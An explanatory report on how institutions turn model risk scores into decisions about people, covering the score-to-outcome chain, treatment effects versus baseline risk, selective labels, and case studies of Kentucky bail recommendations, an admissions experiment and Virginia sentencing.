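# How people turn machine learning outputs into decisions, and the unintended effects on those decided about

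## From a model's score to what happens to a person

Courts, hospitals, schools, police forces, insurers and welfare offices use models to score, flag, match or summarise the people they deal with, and staff then decide what to do about each person. For example, a judge sees a risk category before setting bail, or a nurse gets a page about a patient. Researchers call this an automated decision system, although a human usually still makes the decision. The person affected usually neither sees nor controls the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions that used risk tools for decisions before trial.

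Some deployed tools are simple points systems that a clerk could add up on paper. Others are complex machine learning models, including language models that work on text. The chain of events from the output to the affected person is the same for all of them. Complexity also improves accuracy less than one might expect when a model predicts life events. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, research teams used survey data on families to predict outcomes such as eviction, layoff and school grades. Their machine learning models did about as well as simple benchmarks built on a few well-chosen facts.

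Developers mostly judge these tools by accuracy, which is a weak guide to what happens to people. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial (a study that assigns the intervention by chance, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcomes to it). Accurate dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools had little or no visible effect. A widely used hospital alert missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

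### The chain and its notation

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six symbols to describe what happens between a model and a result. For example, a college may want fewer students to drop out.

- X is the personal data: a student's grades, say.
- R is the score, the estimated chance of the outcome given the data, or R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X). For one student the model returns 0.35.
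- Ŷ is the label. The college picks a threshold t, and a student counts as "at risk" when R(X) > t. With t at 0.30, the student at 0.35 gets the label and a student at 0.29 does not.
- D is the decision: an adviser books an hour with the student, or doesn't.
- Y is the outcome: two years later the student has left, or is still there.
- Z is the institution's policy. It covers whether the college uses the model at all, which advisers see the output, what they can offer a student and what they have to do when a label appears.

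The same letters fit other settings, as in these examples from Raji and colleagues.

| Setting | Personal data (X) | Decision (D) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Credit history | Approval, interest rate | Default within two years |
| Hospital | Patient history and records | Bed allocation, early attention | Sepsis |
| Court | Background and criminal record | Detention, or supportive services | Failure to appear for trial |

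Many systems also recommend an action. The label "high risk" summarises an estimate, but a recommendation such as "do not release without bail" is a policy choice that somebody attached to that estimate. Such recommendations can influence judges' decisions, as Kentucky's bail system shows.

The score R affects the outcome Y only through the decision D. A score that nobody reads doesn't change a student's prospects. Raji and colleagues point out that telling an adviser the risk is 80% does nothing for the student until the adviser does something differently. A student who learns of the label could lose heart or work harder, but this effect also passes through D, because somebody has to decide to tell the student.

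A tool can fail because its output doesn't change decisions, or because the changed decisions don't help anyone. Comparing outcomes only before and after deployment doesn't show which failure occurred. The first calls for a better display or workflow, and the second calls for a better action. To measure the effects, researchers also need to compare similar people with and without a given score, but a model gives people with identical data the same score. A court can make the comparison possible by showing judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others.

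### A thousand people

A model's benefit can shrink at each step between its score and what happens to a person. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 people have a problem. The model flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Staff act on 60% of flags, and the action works half the time.

| Step | People with the problem | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged by the model | 40 | 95 |
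| Acted on by staff | 24 | 57 |
| Helped | 12 | 0 |

So 12 of the 50 get help, and staff also act on 57 people because of false alarms, which are flags on people who do not have the predicted problem. The effect on those 57 depends on the action, and ranges from the nuisance of an unnecessary phone call to the serious harm of an unnecessary night in jail.

The share helped is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, and only the first factor depends on the model. A perfect model, which caught every case and raised no false alarms, would spare the 57 but increase the number helped only from 12 to 15. With the current model, an action that worked three times in four would increase it to 18.

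Lowering the threshold can even reduce the number of people helped. Suppose the model now catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 20% of people without the problem, which makes 45 correct flags and 190 false alarms. If staff still have time for only 81 actions and cannot tell correct flags from false alarms, they reach about 16 of the people with the problem and help about 8, fewer than at the higher threshold.

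Staff would also have noticed some of the 12 without a model, so the system doesn't deserve credit for all of them. The fair comparison is with what the office did before, which may have been to rely on a judge's discretion or a fixed list of priority categories.

### Where intention and result part

There are eight places along the chain where an organisation can intend one thing and get another.

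1. What the model predicts. Organisations tend to predict what they already record. US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients typically cost less than white patients with similar needs, because they faced barriers to getting care, so a tool that looked fair when checked against costs was unfair about need. Liu and colleagues see this less as naivety than as a result of why hospitals collect data, which is largely to bill insurers.

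2. The threshold. It can come from a budget or from weighing missed cases against false alarms. Sometimes nobody outside can trace it: Liu and colleagues found it unclear how anyone had set the cut-offs in a widely circulated decision chart for the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial risk tool.

3. The display. That chart used to mark its higher-risk categories in red, although the absolute risks were low overall. The current version uses shades of green.

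4. The user's beliefs and incentives. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face a public backlash. Nobody can see that a detained person would have stayed out of trouble. In child welfare, researchers have watched caseworkers manipulate a tool's inputs to get the result they wanted, as the only way left to use their own judgement.

5. The available actions. "Supervised release" before trial means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. The same score leads to very different treatment.

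6. The action's real effect. It may be smaller than everyone assumes, or negative. Closer supervision, for example, can turn up more technical violations of the release conditions and leave the person worse off.

7. The chance to appeal. Staff can depart from the output, whereas affected persons can only respond to the decision or contest it afterwards, and for that they need to know that there is something to contest. This matters little if a false alarm ends in a phone call and a great deal if it stops someone's income.

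8. The feedback of decisions into later data. Today's decisions settle whose outcomes the next model learns from.

### Automation bias and override

Of the user's beliefs, trust in the system has drawn the most attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The EU's AI Act uses the term in its rules on human oversight for "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on aviation and monitoring tasks which found that automation bias leads people to miss problems a system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and when they thought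 well of AI. An annotation task has much lower stakes than a bail hearing, but many offices also demand extra effort from staff who disagree with a system, for instance by asking for a written reason.

An override is a decision that departs from what the system recommends. Under the same article of the AI Act, an overseer should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Whether overrides help depends on which recommendations people override. In the example above, staff who decline to act on 40% of flags leave 16 people who have the problem without an intervention and spare 38 people an unnecessary one. Staff with relevant information the model lacked could spare more people an unnecessary intervention and miss fewer who need one.

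People can also trust a system too little. One large pilot randomly assigned some employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and they largely ignored it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from what they would have decided without it. The paper proposes that this probability rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees a score, and falls as the judge sees more "high risk" flags and more of the tool's mistakes. It draws these patterns from earlier psychology research and explores them in simulations, so they remain hypotheses about judges. If they hold, a trial that shows the score in only half of a judge's cases may understate how much the score would affect decisions if the judge saw it in every case.

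### Baseline risk and treatment effect

Even if staff act on every flag, they can pick the wrong people. Suppose a caseworker has one place on a programme that prevents evictions, and two candidates, Ada and Ben. The programme would lower Ada's risk of eviction from 90% to 88%, and Ben's from 40% to 25%.

Baseline risk is the chance of a bad outcome if nothing is done, which is 90% for Ada and 40% for Ben. The treatment effect is how much the action changes that chance, which is 2 percentage points for Ada and 15 for Ben. Ranking by risk gives the place to Ada, which is the wrong choice if the aim is the largest improvement. A hundred places given to people like Ada would prevent 2 evictions, compared with 15 if they went to people like Ben.

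Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without the action and Y(1) their outcome with it, where each equals 1 if the outcome is bad. A risk tool ranks people by their risk without the action, P(Y(0) = 1 | X). Ranking them by how much the action reduces that risk, P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X), produces the largest improvement. This reduction is much harder to estimate, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

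Prediction alone is enough when the effect of the action is already known. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of an umbrella, which keeps people dry whenever it rains, so people can decide whether to carry one from the forecast alone. A doctor considering a drug, by contrast, needs to know whether the patient will do better with it than without it. Most social programmes are more like the drug. People at the highest risk may need more than a programme can give, a possibility *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) raises about outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County.

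*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) describes a large real case of the Ada and Ben problem, an experiment with over 53,000 community college students at the City University of New York. The experiment randomly chose which students got texts and emails about renewing their federal financial aid by the June deadline. The reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then asked who should get reminders if the university could send them only to some students. Choosing the students least likely to file, who seem to need reminders most, did very poorly. Students with a middling chance of filing gained the most, apparently because a reminder was all they lacked. Reminding only half of the students, if chosen well, would have achieved around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

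High-risk people do not necessarily gain least from an intervention. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined five randomised trials, which tested grants to very poor households in India, job training, a remedy for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk gained somewhat more on average, but the gains varied so much that little of the pattern was statistically significant. Targeting by estimated effect clearly did better than targeting by risk only in the class-size trial. In simulations with much better estimates, produced by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, targeting by effect did better in all five. The practical obstacle to targeting by effect is therefore usually that nobody can estimate the effects well enough,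 and ranking by risk is then a defensible fallback.

There is also a moral case for ranking by risk. Ada is almost certain to lose her home, and many people think the worst-off should be helped first, even if the same money would do more for someone else. Some policies explicitly aim to find the worst-off, and Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) analyse this as a goal in its own right in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. They compare what an agency gains from slightly better prediction with what it gains from screening slightly more people, which the agency can use to decide which to pay for.

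Sharma and Wilder examined how strongly a policymaker would have to favour the worst-off for ranking by risk to come out ahead. In the cases where targeting by effect worked at all, the policymaker would typically have to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk about 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. The figure fell as the effect estimates became more biased. It also assumes that only results count, so it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks Ada is owed help regardless of results. It seems hard to defend ranking by risk just because a risk tool happened to be available. Another possible response is to look for something that works better for Ada than a programme worth 2 percentage points.

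### Selective labels and feedback

Estimating either quantity requires past data, which past decisions have shaped. A decision hides what would have happened under the other decision, and the resulting gap in the data is known as selective labels. (The "label" is the recorded outcome, not a category such as "high risk".) D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted to improve its small loans with machine learning. When loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed which decision was right. There were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

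Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would have lent to 100 of those 300. Anywhere from none to all of these 100 might have defaulted, and the existing records can't narrow that range without further assumptions. Bail records have a similar gap. A person held in jail can't miss a court date, so the records don't show whether they would have missed it if released. When a model's own threshold determines who is accepted, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), it also determines which outcomes are available for retraining the model.

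Decisions can also change the outcomes that do get recorded. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited now go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model separates them better, and anyone who checks its accuracy will conclude that the deployment went well.

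*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop involving a scarce treatment that oxygenates blood outside the body. If doctors withhold it from groups with predicted survival below 10%, survival in those groups may get worse, and later improvements in the treatment that might have saved them go unnoticed.

A warning can also lead to an action that prevents the predicted event. In the records, that successful warning looks like a false alarm, so falling accuracy can be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment. If a model's predicted risks match the observed rates in each group both before and after doctors start to use it, its use has changed nobody's outcome.

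## Bail in Kentucky: adding a recommendation to the score

After an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the person can leave jail before trial. The judge can release them without payment or set money bail, a sum they have to put up first. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. People who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Someone can lose their job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

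Courts often introduce a score and a recommendation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky already had a score when its legislature added a recommendation in June 2011. Albright (2025) used this sequence in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

### The bail call and the points

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail by phone. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer describes the charges and the incident, and the judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who can't afford bail can't pay a bondsman to post it.

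From March 2011 to June 2013, the officers used the same 12-question checklist. The state's pretrial agency had built it by fitting a regression to its own records to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
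| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
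| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0–5 points meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. An invented defendant with a pending case, an earlier missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 13 points, or moderate risk. If the officer also couldn't verify that the defendant had a job, benefits or someone supporting them, the total would be 14, or high risk. The judge heard only the label, which was the same for a defendant with 13 points as for one with 6.

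### What changed in June 2011

Kentucky's jail and prison populations had grown for a decade and were straining the state budget. House Bill 463, in force from 8 June 2011, recommended that judges release low and moderate risk defendants without money bail. Albright calls this lenient bail. The bill made no recommendation about high risk defendants. The checklist and the labels did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

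About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups. Before the law, judges had given lenient bail in only about 32% of cases. Recommending lenient bail for scores below 4 would have matched what judges already did. By setting the threshold at 14, the legislature asked judges to release many more people without payment.

The law also required officers to mention the risk label during the call, which they had previously been free to leave out. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the label and the recommendation at the same time, which makes it harder to measure the effect of the recommendation alone.

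### Comparing the groups before and after

A simple comparison of bail decisions before and after June 2011 could mislead. The same bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which may have changed the mix of people who reached the judges. Albright removed those offences, leaving about 131,000 cases.

The first of Albright's two methods, differences-in-differences, uses high risk defendants as a comparison group. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone, such as overcrowded jails, should also raise the lenient bail rate for this group. The method takes the change in the lenient bail rate for low and moderate risk defendants and subtracts the change for high risk defendants. The result is the estimated effect of the law on the defendants to whom the recommendation applied.

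Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31% of low and moderate risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly 50%, while the rate for high risk defendants did not jump similarly. The estimate barely changed when Albright adjusted for the charge, the judge, the county and the defendant's record.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the law. Their paths were parallel before the law, but only over a period of less than three months, because the checklist had changed in March 2011. The jump was abrupt, which is reassuring because a slow divergence between the groups would not have produced it.

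The lenient bail rate also rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by about 15 percentage points from 60% at a score of 0, and by about 10 percentage points from 18% at a score of 13. The increase at 13 was smaller in percentage points but larger relative to its starting rate.

### Thirteen points and fourteen points

Albright's second method, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only cases near the threshold. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation of lenient bail only for the first. Judges couldn't see the points, which Albright reconstructed from court records.

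After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than defendants with 14. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the label also changes from "high" to "moderate" at this threshold, and defendants just above it are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is an increase of about 40%.

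Some judges hadn't heard the labels before the law, which remains a problem. To estimate how common this was, Albright used the other threshold, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same.

| Threshold | What differs across it | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 points | Label | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 13 and 14 points | Label and felony record; after the law, also the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 |

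(Gaps are in percentage points of lenient bail.)

If judges had used the label in every case before the law, the gap at the lower threshold should have stayed the same. It rose from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that they had used the label in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9 = 0.80). The 6.2 points at the upper threshold therefore include the effect of the label in the other 20% of cases.

That effect has an upper limit. Even if the label explained the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points, while judges used it in only 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, and subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation by itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40% for defendants near the threshold.

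The range is less certain than it looks because it leaves out the uncertainty in each estimated gap, and the gaps from before the law are based on little data. It also rests on the assumption that judges who were new to the labels reacted to them as the other judges did.

Albright also ran a simpler check on defendants with a misdemeanour charge and 0 points, who make up 7% of cases. Anyone on the phone could tell that they were low risk, so the label gave the judge no new information. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

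### Better prediction or less blame

Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation would change the decision of a judge who already knows the risk. In the first, the recommendation matters only because it gives the judge information about the defendant. In the second, it means a mistake has less serious consequences for the judge.

Albright's model of the decision builds in the fact that the public can see a bad release but can't tell whether a detention was unnecessary. In the model, the judge sets money bail when

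P(detained) × cost of detaining < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct after lenient bail

where both costs are costs to the judge, such as criticism or a lost election.

The second theory can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that money bail leads to detention half the time, that detaining someone causes the judge 2 units of trouble, and that a release that goes wrong causes 10. Money bail then causes an expected 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of trouble, so the judge prefers it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the legislature recommends release, a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame. Suppose a release that goes wrong then causes the judge only 5 units of trouble. The judge now prefers money bail only when the risk is above 20%, and so releases a defendant with a 15% risk who would previously have been given money bail, although nobody's estimate of the risk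 has changed.

Under the first theory, Kentucky judges who already knew the label should have made the same decisions as before, because a recommendation based on the label gave them no new information. Under the second, lenient bail should have become more common only for low and moderate risk defendants, and it did. Defendants with 0 points are the hardest to explain under the first theory.

Still, the results are stronger evidence against the first theory than for the second, because no one measured how much blame the judges expected. Some may have followed the recommendation because they thought judges should respect the legislature's wishes, or because overriding it took a little effort. In another version of the abstract, Albright says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is also consistent with these explanations.

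Evidence from elsewhere makes the blame explanation more plausible. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also make leniency riskier. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A school therapist who uses software that flags students at risk of self-harm asked how anyone could let a student go after such a warning.

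*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that judges facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. So a score can protect a judge from criticism even without a recommendation, and that protection doesn't necessarily favour the defendant.

Albright discusses two other studies of how much recommendations affect decisions. In one, release rates fell by 50% when US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their detention tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. The other found that when a clerical error changed the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines, judges' sentences moved in the same direction, even though the error added no information about the defendant.

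### What the law did for defendants

Judges decide whether to set lenient bail, but what matters most to a defendant is whether they get out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate among low and moderate risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

The four points are consistent with Albright's 15. Before the law, 63% of these defendants got out, and many of them had paid. The Intercept (2020), drawing on a 2018 study by legal scholar Megan Stevenson, reports that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. If 13 more people in every 100 left without posting bail, but only four more left jail at all, about nine would probably have paid to get out under the old practice. The law saved those nine money, and perhaps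 some time in jail, but it changed less for people too poor to pay.

By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in release without payment had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The overall release rate fell faster, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the 30–40% figure covers roughly the first two years of the recommendation and is weak evidence of its lasting effect.

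It is unclear why the effect faded. The recommendation was still in place, so it should still have protected judges, but perhaps the protection was weaker than they had first thought. Albright cites research finding that judges become harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. A few such cases could outweigh a recommendation from the state capital, particularly for elected judges like Kentucky's. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform. But New Jersey's reform was much broader than a risk tool, so the comparison can't show how much the appointments mattered.

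Judges varied widely around the average. Some of Kentucky's judges released more than 70% of low and moderate risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37% this way, and so overrode the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Studies in Virginia and in Dane County, Wisconsin, have examined whether such overrides are sound.

Kentucky later tried a programme that left judges less to decide. It automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimated that the programme cut the total hours these people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

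The automatic rule covered only low-level cases, so its results may not apply to everyone with a moderate risk label. In those cases, less detention came with more missed court dates, which gives an idea of the trade-off. How bad the missed dates are depends partly on why people missed them, because someone who forgot may need only a reminder.

### Counties, judges and race

The recommendation was the same for Black and white defendants with the same label, but according to Albright, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe the result of Albright's earlier paper (2019) as a widening of racial disparities in pretrial detention.

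A gap of this kind can arise in two ways, and a statewide figure combines them. The first is differences between counties. Suppose a state has two counties, and judges in both give lenient bail to 30% of low and moderate risk defendants, whether Black or white. After the law, judges in the first county raise the rate to 60%, while judges in the second ignore the recommendation. If 80% of the state's white defendants live in the first county and 80% of its Black defendants live in the second, the statewide rate becomes 54% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants. This is an 18-point gap, even though no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

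This mechanism requires counties to respond differently to the same law, and Kentucky's bail practices vary from place to place. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy reports on those differences in *Disparate Justice: Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail*.

The other way is for one judge to treat similar people differently. For example, a judge might accept the recommendation for a white defendant with 10 points and override it for a Black defendant with the same score. In Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, Stevenson described how this might happen, saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk when the defendant was Black. Judges can read the label either way because it comes without a percentage.

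To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare defendants with the same score before the same judge. Comparing people with the same score across the whole state accounts for measured risk but not for differences between counties. If whole counties ignore the law, the state could try to get the judges there to follow it, but if individual judges apply it unequally, more use of the recommendation in every county might still leave Black defendants at a disadvantage.

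Most of these defendants may still have been better off under the law, because lenient bail became more common overall. But the law was meant to spare low- and moderate-risk people from money bail, and Black defendants got less of that benefit, a difference the average effect doesn't show.

### A score without a recommendation

Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation when the score stayed the same. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a highly selective US university that changed the score and offered no recommendation. In the 2022 cycle, admissions officers there reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with a model's score from 1 to 10 that reflected the predicted chance of admission.

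The researchers wanted to know whether a higher score makes an officer more likely to admit the same applicant. Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so they built two models in the same way, one from a single year of past admissions and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random, with no measure of how uncertain it was. The experiment therefore tested how that uncertainty affected decisions, but not how telling officers about it would affect them.

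Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance. It didn't grow steadily as the models disagreed more, and there was no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10.

The result rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. One point would still be a quarter of a 4% admission rate, so a moderate influence on a small number of applicants could have gone undetected.

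Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but discounted small differences. They think several features of the setting may have protected applicants from an unlucky score. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and didn't admit or reject anyone based on a threshold. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters, whereas a Kentucky judge had a few minutes on the phone.

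The contrast with Kentucky fits the idea that a recommendation influences people in a way that a score alone may not. An admissions officer who disregards an 8 has not gone against anyone's advice, and the public is unlikely to hear of it. But the two settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the recommendation's effect. An experiment could isolate it by showing every officer the score and adding "recommend admission" for a random half of the high scorers.

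## Judges who depart from the score: sentencing in Virginia and bail in Dane County

Kentucky's judges often overrode the lenient recommendation. Whether such overrides do harm depends on what judges know that isn't in the tool's data, and on what they are trying to achieve. A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that following an algorithm's predictions when choosing whom to detain before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without putting more people in jail. But in most courts the judge makes the final decision, and studies of sentencing in Virginia and bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, examined how judges use that discretion.

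### Virginia's tool for diverting low-risk felons

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent felons out of jail or prison, and told a new sentencing commission to find those least likely to reoffend. The commission took a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, found which traits went with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community, and turned those traits into a points checklist. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

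The checklist covers the offence, the criminal record, gender, age, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison.

Only people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud can qualify, and only if they have no violent conviction and the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The commission set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 25% fell below it. For this group, the front sheet of the judge's papers has a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative to jail is probation or something similar. The alternative to prison, which means more than 12 months, can also be a shorter stay in jail.

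The guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside the recommended range has to justify it in writing. The ticked box adds diversion to the range and removes nothing, so a judge who ignores it and gives the usual sentence doesn't have to explain why, whereas judges in Kentucky had to give at least a short reason. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence have already agreed, so prosecutors partly made some of the "judges' decisions" below.

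*Judging Risk* says others have hailed Virginia's instrument as a national model, and examines why decision-makers so often use such tools inconsistently. Virginia's judges differ in how much they use theirs. One dismissed it, telling researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey, half the judges said they always or almost always considered the result, and 38% said they relied primarily on judicial experience.

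### Sentences moved but the totals didn't

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but that neither incarceration nor reoffending detectably fell. An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), reported that defendants who scored just above the threshold, and so narrowly missed the recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. The tool also changed sentences far from the threshold, shortening them by roughly 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and lengthening them by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

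To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002, much as Albright did in Kentucky. The estimates in their *Online Appendix* (2023) are close to zero. The share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval about −0.7 to 2.7). Felony reconviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points (about −0.3 to 1.9), so if the tool reduced reoffending at all, the reduction was tiny. When the three years are counted from release instead, the rise is 1.6 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

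Incarceration stayed about level partly because judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Judges also seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for a harsher sentence, although they had not been asked to. Jail time shifted from people with low scores to people with high scores.

On a separate tool for sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left it unchanged, so the policy could only authorise longer sentences. Defendants just above the lowest threshold got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But average sentences fell by around 24% among people convicted of rape, the only group in the before-and-after comparison. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency, which may also explain Kentucky's results.

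Moving jail time towards people with high scores should still have prevented some crime, but it didn't. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that jail cancelled the benefit by making people more likely to offend later. Defendants just above the threshold were jailed more than those just below it, and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

A more convincing reason is that the predictions were weak. When a randomly chosen person who reoffended is compared with a randomly chosen person who didn't, Virginia's tool gives the reoffender the higher score 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine learning model from much more data and reached only 59.1%. They think the figures are low partly because the tool covers a fairly uniform group of people convicted of low-level offences, who are hard to tell apart.

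Judges also used the tool less over time. In the early years they diverted 45–50% of the people it recommended for diversion, and later 35–40%. The jump in sentences at the threshold was largest in the first two years.

### Whom the judges spared

Judges departed from the score in systematic ways. The table compares defendants who had the same risk score, recommended guideline sentence and judge. The percentages are approximate conversions of the estimates in the appendix.

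| Defendant | Sentence compared with similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Woman | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The gap for young defendants barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac also held constant the prediction from their own model, which used more of the defendant's record. This is some evidence against the possibility that judges could see that some of these people were lower-risk than their scores indicated. Judges may still have noticed things that neither model captured, but it would be odd if those things made under-23s in particular look safe, since young people reoffend more.

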